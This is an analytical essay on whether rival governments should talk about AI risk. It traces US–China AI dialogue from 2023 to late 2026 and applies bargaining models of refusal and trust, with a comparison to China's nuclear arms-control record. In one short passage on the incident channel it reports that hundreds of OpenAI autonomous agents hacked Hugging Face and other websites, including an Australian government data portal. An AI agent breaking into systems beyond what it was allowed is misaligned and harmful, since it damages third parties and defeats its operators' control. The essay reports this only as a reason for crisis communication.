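# Talking or refusing to talk with rivals about AI limits and verification

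## What counts as engagement, and how US–China AI talks stopped and restarted

Governments that compete over artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether to discuss its dangers with each other. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, face the same decision about their competitors. Talks could cover anything from an emergency phone line to binding limits on what anyone may build, as well as verification, the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement. Some officials believe that refusing to talk protects a lead, while others believe it gives up information or a say in rules that will arrive anyway. The largest case is the United States and China, whose companies make the world's most powerful models. Their presidents first discussed AI risk in 2023, and official talks lapsed after 2024 and resumed in 2026.

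### Steps of engagement and forms of refusal

Engagement is direct contact with a rival about AI risks or rules. It comes in steps, each committing a party to more than the last.

| Step | What it involves | US and China, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency line | Each side can reach the other quickly when something goes wrong | Both agreed to one in September; it was not working in mid-November |
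| Technical exchange | Specialists compare methods on a narrow subject, such as testing a model before release | Washington said in November that it expected one |
| Dialogue | Officials exchange views or technical practice without bargaining over commitments | First round under the current US administration in September |
| Negotiation | Officials put forward proposals for an agreement | Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" in November but gave no date for talks |
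| Signed agreement | Both sides put their names to written commitments | None on AI limits |
| Verified agreement | Each side also lets the other check that it complies | None on AI limits |

The table orders forms of engagement by level of commitment, not chronologically. The United States and China made a shared promise about nuclear weapons in 2024, but two years later they still had no working emergency line. Such a promise is much more than dialogue but less than a signed agreement. Unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 2, are not in the table because the scholars, scientists and former officials who attend cannot bind their governments.

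Refusal also takes several forms. A government can decline contact or walk out of talks that have started. It can set a precondition that the rival will not meet, which lets it refuse while sounding willing. It can also hold a meeting without inviting the rival, even while planning to meet it separately. In mid-November 2026, for instance, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, days before President Donald Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China was not among the signatories, and a Chinese spokesperson objected to closed groupings in the sector, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

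A state can accept one step and refuse the next, so whether it counts as refusing to engage depends on the step. Trump agreed to an AI alert system with Xi in September 2026 but showed little enthusiasm for further guardrails, since he did not want to put the American lead at risk, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

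### From Woodside to Lima, and the lapse

The first high-level US–China talks on the dangers of AI took place in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting a direct line for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the leaders authorised follow-up diplomacy. In Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or remote computing to a rival.

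In Lima that November, President Joe Biden and Xi reached an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons, but accounts of its scope differ. The Los Angeles Times describes a deal to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The AFP report in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* describes a narrower deal, in which humans must remain in control of the decision to fire. That would still let a military use AI to sort satellite images or flag a possible launch, as long as a person decided how to respond.

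The narrower version is very likely correct. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants the two countries to build on the Lima statement, first by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and then by adding detailed, operational controls. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that he also calls a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He probably wouldn't have written that if the presidents had already agreed to a ban.

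Then the contact lapsed. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that it "didn't seem particularly interested". Sullivan was describing his successors, so his account deserves some caution, but it is consistent with Concordia AI's count, in May 2026, of two years without a formal US–China discussion of AI risk. He describes a refusal through lack of interest, with no walk-out or stated condition. Meanwhile, some prominent Chinese figures were asking for more contact. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January 2026 for the official dialogue to resume, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich a month later.

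### Mythos and the return to talks

In the spring of 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could get into government databases, banks and hospitals. US officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel ahead of Trump's visit to Beijing. A senior official said the channel's form was still undecided. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in the same report that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks on AI governance with China.

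Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads Washington's relations with China, said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement did not specify its scope. Bessent also suggested, Concordia AI noted, that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took eighteen weeks to begin.

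On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. The agencies added that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Beijing called the charge groundless. Twelve days later, Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads on trade, in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports both events. The accusations evidently did not prevent the meeting, though they may have kept its agenda short.

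China's Commerce Ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", in the words of Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier, but not under that mechanism. The officials who bargain over tariffs now run the AI dialogue as well. Sun had told AFP in May that the atmosphere would be better if the two sides kept chip exports for separate meetings, and this arrangement probably makes that separation harder.

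Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published nearly matching accounts of its AI outcomes. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", with the next exchange in November. The White House fact sheet, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), schedules the exchange "by November" and replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. Exchanging views counts as dialogue under the table above, and neither text commits anyone to negotiate. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the summit ended without a formal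 AI agreement. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### The incident channel

The direct line for serious AI incidents, or incident channel, is the most concrete product of the September meetings, but the public texts leave most of it undefined. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by AFP in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash, and who sits at each end of the line. Sun similarly says a working system needs named contact points, a way to classify incidents and procedures for emergency communication.

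Events of the past summer show what the line is for. In July, about 700 autonomous agents belonging to the US developer OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also acknowledged that its bots had broken into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by AFP, asks what would happen if agents like these got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He writes that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A phone line could help, but only if someone answers. Washington tried and failed to get through to Beijing in 1999, when American aircraft hit China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

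Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore questions how effectively the two governments will use the channel, and The Straits Times notes that it does not involve the private sector. In the July case the agents belonged to a company, so its engineers would presumably have known what had happened before anyone at the Treasury did. As of mid-November the channel was not yet operational. Reuters' sources said that contact still ran largely through senior officials speaking directly, according to VOA.

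### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York what Washington wanted from the next summit. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control of the technology. He added that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences.

Six days later the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts Chinese companims' remote access to advanced AI chips and servers. The rule targets Chinese firms that cannot buy the best chips and instead rent time on them in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas capacity would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to a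 Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with China, therefore helped draft the new restriction in the same month.

Beijing objected to the rule but kept talking. Its Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures, yet on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets this as Beijing waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

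Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the rule came out. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover much more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Bessent reported the understanding, but it appeared in no written statement after the talks, as a later VOA report points out. The Chinese account in Global Times (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions.

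Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, raises the question of whether a commander can approve a whole operation or someone must confirm each strike. If approving the operation is enough, an army could comply while software picked every target. For now, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as one side's description of a conversation.

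Trump went further on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to the NPR report in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details or timetable. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules rather than to a deal between two governments, but he has not said so.

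The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that both sides had confirmed the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, but whether it took place is unconfirmed. As of 5 December, the presidents were due to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to aif.ru's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), but the report lists no topics for their meeting. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had hollowed out the summit's own agenda and cast the event as a setting for the two leaders. Any AI talks there will therefore probably be bilateral. The chip rule is an obvious candidate for discussion, since Beijing prefers to manage such disputes with Trump in person.

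### Four positions, and what to measure them against

People who followed these events in 2026 held roughly four positions. The first is to refuse to talk, on the belief that the winner of the AI race takes everything. Mehta ascribed that belief to most US policymakers in May. The second is to talk but sign nothing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials valued talks for the insight they give into Chinese advances and weaknesses, which does not require a signed agreement. The third is to talk narrowly while adding pressure, as the Trump administration did in November. The fourth is to negotiate formal limits. Sun wants "red lines" on AI in nuclear command that both countries can accept, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

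Which of these serves a government best depends on how it measures help and harm. The usual measure is security, meaning how far ahead the refuser stays and what the rival can do to it. A government can also consider its influence over the rules and standards that others adopt, and its reputation, meaning what rivals, allies and voters conclude about a party that stays away. The risk of an AI accident is different because an accident can hurt a country regardless of who is ahead or who caused it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, belonged to a leading American company. A government that declines to share its testing methods might protect its security edge but also make a rival more likely to release a dangerous model without testing it properly.

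Using any of these measures also requires estimating what the talks would have produced if the refuser had attended, and people disagree about that even in hindsight. American participants came away from Geneva disappointed, while Concordia AI credits the meeting with producing the Lima statement six months later.

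## What a rival infers from an offer to talk or a refusal

### The fear of looking weak

Well before talks produce anything, each side draws conclusions from whether the other is willing to hold them. Governments rely heavily on such clues. In *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, Trager (2016) reports that about half of the inferences British foreign policy officials recorded between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters.

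Leaders seem to fear most that a rival will take their willingness to talk as a sign of weakness, which political scientists call adverse inference. Oriana Skylar Mastro, a political scientist at Stanford University, built a theory of wartime diplomacy around this idea in *The Costs of Conversation*. She argues that before leaders agree to talk, they weigh how likely the enemy is to see them as weak and what the enemy could do about it. The enemy's opinion matters much less if it has already committed all its forces, because it has no troops or bombers in reserve to press harder with.

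The 1962 war between China and India is one of Mastro's cases. Before China attacked, its intelligence services had judged that India had little ability to escalate, and China was open to talks. Indian leaders thought they had not yet proved that they could withstand the fighting, and they kept refusing to talk even after China declared a ceasefire and returned territory it had seized. This account of both sides comes from *Talking to the Enemy*, a later paper in which Mastro and Siegel turn the theory into a formal model.

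Silence between warring states is common. Mastro and Siegel find that talks never began in almost 60 percent of the wars between states since 1945, and in about half of those wars both sides refused. They count only direct talks without preconditions, so some of these enemies may have communicated through intermediaries. The figure also doesn't show why the parties didn't talk directly.

The best evidence on motives comes from North Vietnam. In the first three years of the war, Hanoi ignored or rejected more than 2,000 American attempts to open talks. Captured party documents and Mastro's interviews with Vietnamese veterans and diplomats show that the leadership always meant to talk eventually but worried about timing. The premier wanted to avoid any position that "the US might understand as a sign of weakness", because Washington could still send many more forces. In January 1968 the North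 launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam. The offensive failed militarily, but it convinced Washington that Hanoi could keep fighting. President Lyndon Johnson then announced a partial bombing halt and said he would not run again. Hanoi agreed to talks in April, although the Americans had not met its preconditions.

Hanoi's fear that an offer to talk would look weak was probably justified, since even the Americans who favoured diplomacy were working out how to combine it with more military pressure. But the fear is evidence of what Hanoi expected Washington to think, and it can't show what Washington would have concluded from an offer in 1966. The political scientist Dan Reiter asks in *Book review roundtable* (2019, with Parameswaran and colleagues) whether agreeing to talk really conveys weakness or whether the idea is the diplomatic equivalent of "an urban myth",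 and he suggests testing it in the laboratory.

A state may also refuse to talk for other reasons. James Fearon, whose 1995 model of war Mastro and Siegel extend, describes two in *Roundtable XII-6* (2021), by Goldstein, Fearon and colleagues. At the start of a war, both sides may expect to win and see nothing to discuss. Or one side may believe the other would break any deal, as the Allies believed of Nazi Germany when they demanded unconditional surrender. Fearon still thinks concern for reputation explains many refusals, particularly those that continue after the fighting has made clear which side is stronger.

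### A model of who opens talks

Mastro and Siegel's first model isolates what a state infers from its rival's offer to talk or its silence. Two states, A and B, are fighting over a prize worth 1. If they fight on, A wins with probability p. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, so A can expect p − cA from war and B can expect 1 − p − cB. B knows cB, but A knows only the range it falls in. A is already willing to talk. B can stay silent, in which case the war continues, or incur a cost k to open talks. If B opens talks, A demands a share of the prize, and B either accepts what is left or goes back to fighting.

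Some illustrative numbers help. Let p be 0.5 and cA be 0.1, and let cB be anything from 0 to 0.4, with every value equally likely. Suppose first that opening talks is free, so k is 0. If A demands 0.5 + y, B accepts when its war cost is at least y. A's expected payoff is then

(1 − y/0.4) × (0.5 + y) + (y/0.4) × 0.4

The first part covers the Bs that accept, and the second covers those that fight on and leave A with its war payoff of 0.4. The total is highest when y is 0.15, so A demands 0.65 of the prize. A B with a war cost of 0.15 gets 0.35 whether it takes the deal or fights. Bs with higher costs do better by talking, while those with lower costs stay silent.

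Before B moves, A's best estimate of B's war cost is 0.20, the middle of the range. Once B opens talks, A knows the cost is between 0.15 and 0.4 and raises its estimate to 0.275. A correctly draws the adverse inference that B is weaker than A had thought.

Yet this bad impression doesn't hurt B, because it doesn't change what A demands. A would have demanded 0.65 even if every possible B had been forced to attend, because that was already its best demand. After B opens, A still has no reason to ask for more.

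Now suppose that opening talks has a small cost, k = 0.02, which might come from disheartened allies or from a rival that fights harder. If A demands 0.65, B gets 0.35 minus 0.02, or 0.33. With a war cost of 0.16, B could get 0.34 by fighting, so it stays silent, as it does with any war cost below 0.17. A can work this out, so if B does open talks, A infers that B's war cost is at least 0.17 and demands 0.67. B then stays silent if its war cost is below 0.19, so A raises its demand to 0.69, and so on. By the thirteenth demand, 0.89, B wouldn't gain from talking even with the highest possible war cost. B can foresee this whatever its war cost, so it never opens talks.

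The same thing happens for any k above 0. A always demands enough to leave the most reluctant B at the table with exactly what war would give it, so that B gains nothing to offset the penalty for coming. But this result depends on A making a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Mastro and Siegel show that when B has all the bargaining power, talks fail only if k exceeds some threshold. Most real negotiations fall between these extremes, so a small penalty for looking weak would often make talks less likely without ruling them out.

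### How talks become safe to open

In the second model, opening talks can hurt B because of how A reacts. A sees whether B opens talks and can then escalate, at some loss to itself. Escalating raises A's chance of winning if B is fragile but has no effect if B is resilient, meaning able to absorb an escalation and carry on. Resilience differs from power, so a weak insurgent army can be more resilient than a strong state.

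Suppose escalation would raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.7 if B is fragile, but wouldn't change it if B is resilient. Either way, escalation would harm A as much as a 0.08 drop in its chance of winning. If A thinks there is a 70 percent chance that B is resilient, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, so escalation isn't worth it. Then B asks to talk. This suggests that B is finding the war hard to bear, and such states tend to be less resilient, so A now thinks the chance that B is resilient is lower, perhaps 50 percent. The expected gain rises to 0.10 and A escalates. B's offer has led to a harder war, which is what Hanoi feared.

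Mastro and Siegel find two solutions to this problem. The simpler one is for A to lose more by escalating than it gains. If that loss were 0.12 in the example, A would hold back even after an offer, and B could open talks safely.

The other way out is a signal that only a resilient state can send, such as fighting a long campaign under heavy bombing. A can then tell the two kinds of B apart. It doesn't escalate against the resilient ones, so they can talk without fear. It escalates against the fragile ones whether or not they talk, so they lose nothing by talking either. Mastro and Siegel think this second situation may explain why talks began within a month or two in seven wars since 1945, including the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999.

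Trying to force a rival to the table can therefore backfire. Pressure makes any later offer to talk look like surrender, even if the side applying it tries to help the rival save face. Robert Trager, another of the reviewers in Goldstein and colleagues, replies that pressure has sometimes worked, and that some losing states opened talks to buy time. Todd Hall, also in that collection, objects that Mastro says little about the benefits of talking. A large enough benefit, such as avoiding a shared disaster, could persuade a state to risk looking weak.

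### Refusal as a sign of hostility

A state that stays silent to avoid looking weak may look dangerous instead. Robert Jervis compared these two risks in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In his deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor, and concessions encourage it. In his spiral model, both states want only to be safe, but each arms itself in ways that frighten the other. Each assumes its rival knows it means no harm, so it mistakes the rival's fear for aggression. Firmness is the right policy against an aggressor but makes a spiral worse, and a government often can't tell which situation it faces.

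Andrew Kydd later modeled this problem with game theory in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He treats trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In a simple example of how much trust restraint requires, two states each decide whether to hold back or race. The first state's payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
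| --- | --- | --- |
| First state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| First state races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to the first state, racing while its rival holds back is worth 2, mutual racing is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. Let t be the first state's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to its rival being well-meaning. If a well-meaning rival holds back and a hostile one races, restraint is worth 3t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing when t is 0.5 or more.

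If trust starts at 0.8 and the rival refuses to talk, the first state's conclusion should depend on how often each kind of rival would refuse. If hostile states refuse 90 percent of the time and well-meaning ones 20 percent, the probability that a rival is well-meaning and refuses is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the probability that it is hostile and refuses is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Trust falls to 0.16/0.34, or 0.47, and the first state races. If well-meaning states instead refuse 60 percent of the time, trust falls only to 0.73 and the first state still holds back.

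| Hostile states refuse | Well-meaning states refuse | Trust after a refusal | Trust after an acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A refusal is informative only to the extent that the two kinds of state behave differently. In the bottom row they behave alike, so the first state learns nothing. In the third row, hostile states may attend readily, perhaps to stall, so the first state learns little from a refusal and even less from an acceptance. This is why Kydd emphasises gestures that involve sacrifice or risk. A gesture reassures a rival only if a hostile state would have been unlikely to make it, and attending a meeting involves little sacrifice or risk.

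When hostile states refuse to talk 90 percent of the time, a refusal lowers trust below 0.5 only if well-meaning states refuse less than 22.5 percent of the time. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so two analysts can see the same refusal and reasonably recommend opposite policies.

If well-meaning states also fear that talking will make them look weak, they will often refuse, and a refusal is then little evidence of hostility. Rivals don't seem to allow for this. Hall points out that in Mastro's cases, governments met with silence were baffled or applied pressure that made things worse. He repeats a remark by Zhou Enlai, China's premier, about India in 1962: "They wouldn't talk with us! What can I do?" American commentators likewise blamed Hanoi's silence on a misunderstanding or a bombing pause that was too short. A government that underestimates how often cautious states refuse will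 see too much hostility in each refusal.

### China's refusal of nuclear arms talks

China has turned down nuclear arms talks often enough to test what a rival can infer from an offer to talk or a refusal. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join three-way talks with the United States and Russia. China, which had a few hundred warheads while the other two had several thousand each, declined. In July 2020 a senior Chinese official said that China would gladly take part once the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, a condition the United States was never going to meet.

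Beijing had reasons to refuse that had little to do with hostility. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote at the time that China did not see joining the major powers' arms control as in its interest. In *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, Zhao (2020) thought that pressure on it to join was nevertheless growing. According to The Diplomat's *The United States, China, and the Future of Arms Control* (2020), Chinese strategists regarded arms control as a way for the stronger party to undermine the weaker one, and the bureaucracy lacked the expertise to draft its own proposals. In a separate article that September, Zhao (2020) described China's arms control specialists as scattered and lacking influence, so that nothing could proceed without the top leader's approval. A government in that position might well refuse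 even if its intentions were peaceful.

The United States and China held one official round of nuclear arms control talks, in Washington in November 2023. The Americans wanted to learn about China's nuclear plans, and a senior official complained afterwards that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese wanted some sign that Washington would stop treating the relationship as "strategic competition" and apparently saw none. Kulacki (2024) describes both disappointments in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. In January 2024 a White House official urged Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing risk, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

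On 17 July 2024 China suspended the talks. Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and said China would resume contact only if Washington respected its "core interests". Since the November round, the United States had approved four arms packages for Taiwan worth a total of about $1 billion, according to figures in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). The State Department replied that linking the talks to arms sales increased the risk of an arms race.

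Many Americans took these refusals as evidence of bad faith. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that China is building up its nuclear forces to gain power at America's expense and is unlikely to give up that goal in negotiations. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, has since extended the inference to AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he cites Beijing's "longstanding refusal" of substantive arms control as a reason to expect bad faith in AI talks too.

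McGuire's argument is weaker, however, because he also distrusts China's requests for talks. He writes that China has long sought a dialogue on AI safety, and he takes that as a sign that it wants access to American technology. If refusing nuclear talks and asking for AI talks both lower his trust, then his distrust doesn't depend on whether China agrees to talk. In the table above, a refusal can reduce trust only if an acceptance would have raised it. McGuire could fairly answer that he is judging how China behaves during talks. He points to Geneva, where Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chips. That behavior is better evidence than whether China accepted or refused talks.

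Chinese accounts of the same record begin with China's position as the weaker power. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) reports that for decades Beijing avoided official nuclear talks with Washington because it feared giving away sensitive information or being taken advantage of by a stronger rival. More recently, senior officials have wanted a political settlement in which Washington accepts China's system of government and its core interests before the two sides discuss warheads. The suspicion was still evident in March 2026, when the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, carried a commentary saying that China would not fall into an American arms control "trap" (trackingpeoplesdaily, 2026, *China's 2026 Legislative Agenda*).

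China kept a small arsenal for decades and avoided official talks throughout. It refused talks even while it was restrained, so the rate at which a well-meaning China would refuse must be fairly high, and the second row of the table probably fits better than the first. The missile silos are much stronger evidence than a refusal that its intentions have changed. Trager recalls Jervis's distinction between signals, which a state can manipulate, and indices, such as its resources, which it can't. The more than 300 new silos in the desert are closer to an index, although observers still can't tell from them what the missiles are for.

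Kulacki sees a sign of good faith in an unofficial meeting held in Shanghai four months after the Washington round. The Chinese side brought 17 people as well as a group of young scientists and analysts, and it insisted on a session for young scholars over initial American objections. Kulacki takes this as an investment in future negotiations. It is modest evidence of good faith, since training experts would also help a state that wanted to bargain harder. At the same meeting, a veteran Chinese participant said he had "lost heart", and Kulacki thinks reports of such views helped persuade the leadership to suspend the official talks.

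China's worry about a stronger rival loosely fits Mastro's theory. But if fear of looking weak were the main obstacle, China should have become readier to talk as its arsenal grew. Zhao finds that China's conditions for joining talks on reductions instead became stricter over time. A defender of the theory could reply that Hanoi also held out until it had proved itself, and that Beijing's buildup isn't finished. Zhao's own explanation seems more likely. Chinese leaders expect a larger arsenal to make Washington more accommodating on other issues too, so they see little reason to settle the nuclear question separately.

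If so, the policy hasn't worked. Zhao judges that Beijing's reluctance left Americans more disillusioned with diplomacy and Washington more determined to build countermeasures, but no closer to the political commitment China wanted. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, lapsed on 5 February 2026. China's buildup was one reason Washington declined to renew it, according to a Chinese-language introduction to a later essay by Zhao. In that essay, *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* in Foreign Affairs, Zhao argues that each country fears the other would use nuclear weapons first, although neither relies on doing so, a pattern very close to Jervis's spiral.

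Refusing didn't reliably make China look strong, either. When Beijing rejected Trump's call for denuclearisation talks in August 2025, Blaine Holt, a retired US Air Force general, called the refusal a symptom of a party and army "mired in crisis". His comment appears in *China flips the script on nuclear arms control*, an opinion piece in The Hill. Holt offers little support for this reading, but it shows how little control a country has over how others interpret its refusal.

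### What carries over to AI

Mastro limited her theory to war, but AI talks take place in peacetime. Patricia Kim, a China specialist who reviewed Mastro's book in Reiter and colleagues, thinks the theory applies more widely, because parties to all kinds of disputes fear looking weak and inviting more pressure. In AI, escalation would mean developing models faster or tightening export controls. Resilience would mean being able to keep building frontier models despite those controls, through domestic chips, more efficient training or leverage over materials the rival needs.

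Bessent stated this logic most clearly in an interview during the Beijing summit on 14 May 2026. He said Washington could hold such talks "because we are in the lead" (CNBC's original report, *U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He added that he doubted the same discussions would be happening if China were equally far ahead. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives that passage more fully.

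The remark fits Mastro's theory in one way. A state that everyone knows to be ahead can offer talks without looking weak, much as China could with India in 1962. But according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, Bessent also said that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. Bessent, the official in charge of the talks, was drawing an adverse inference on television from China's willingness to talk. A Chinese official who had warned that agreeing to talk would look weak could have cited the remark as proof.

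That same month, McGuire proposed the response that a weaker party would expect under Mastro's theory. He wanted a narrow dialogue on safety together with a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls. By November, Washington was doing something similar with its rule on remote access to chips. American officials had their own reasons to restrict remote access, and they had been restricting chips for years while no talks were taking place, so the timing does not show that China's willingness to talk caused the rule.

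That history may explain why Beijing kept talking. In Mastro and Siegel's second model, a fragile state can open talks when escalation is coming anyway, because staying silent wouldn't protect it. If Chinese leaders expect tighter chip controls whatever they do, they lose little by attending. The same reasoning applies to development speed. Companies in both countries already build new models about as fast as their chips, money and engineers allow, so a rival that learns its opponent is worried can't speed up much.

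Other parts of the model fit AI talks badly. A and B divide a fixed prize, so whatever one gains the other loses. But an AI accident or a terrorist with a stolen model could hurt both, so both could gain from preventing it. The model also ends in a demand that B must accept or reject, whereas the present US–China dialogue contains no demands for a share of anything. Export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI in New York, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Because there is no demand to raise, the unravelling in the first model can't start in the same way. A side that looks weak could still lose something outside the talks, in chip policy or with voters at home.

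When the leader proposes limits, its rival is more likely to suspect a trick than weakness. In 2026 American technology executives called for slower AI development in the interest of safety, and China's Foreign Ministry dismissed this as "fear-mongering". The response resembles the old Chinese view of arms control as a tool of the stronger party. The United States would probably have to give up something visible before Beijing took an American proposal to slow down as goodwill.

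Both inferences weaken when contact is routine. Mastro and Siegel note that some states that refuse to talk in their second model would do better if every state had to attend, because rivals could then infer nothing from attendance. Mastro has therefore recommended that the United States and China declare in advance that they will always be open to talks in wartime. Kristopher Ramsay, another reviewer in Goldstein and colleagues, wonders why states don't already do this if it would solve the problem so easily. One possible answer is that a state that has refused for years has to make a conspicuous exception to start talking.

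Bessent said in November that the US–China AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", ChinaTechNews.com reported. The two governments now schedule its rounds in advance, so a rival can infer little about weakness from attendance. Refusal is now probably more revealing, because cancelling a scheduled round would attract a lot of attention.

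## Whether negotiating grants a rival recognition or legitimacy

A government that isn't worried about looking weak may still refuse to talk because it thinks the meeting itself would benefit its rival. People who make this objection often conflate three claims. The legal claim is that talking implies recognizing the rival as a state, or as the lawful government of one. The claim about rank is that a meeting raises the rival's standing by treating it as a power that others must consult. The claim about conduct is that meeting a government that oppresses its people or steals technology signals acceptance of what it does.

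Negotiating with a rival can raise its status without granting it formal recognition. President Richard Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and a visit is about the greatest mark of status an American president can give. Yet the United States did not recognise the People's Republic as the government of China until January 1979.

### What the law says

Negotiating with a rival does not imply recognition, according to Crawford (2019) in *Recognition of states and governments*, a chapter of the standard textbook *Brownlie's Principles of Public International Law*. Nor does attending the same conference or joining the same multilateral treaty. Crawford writes that recognition depends on a state's intention, and that only a few acts imply this intention when it is unstated: concluding a bilateral treaty, formally opening diplomatic relations and, probably, giving the other side's consul permission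 to work.

That list concerns the recognition of states. After the Communist victory in 1949, the dispute was over which government represented China, since nobody doubted that a Chinese state existed. Crawford treats the recognition of governments as a closely related but separate question. The United States applied the same test to both. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that the United States and China had both signed an agreement on Laos, "but we do not recognize the Red Chinese regime". Ker-Lindsay (2015) quotes him in *Engagement without recognition* and concludes that if a government keeps stating that it doesn't recognise a contested state, it hasn't.

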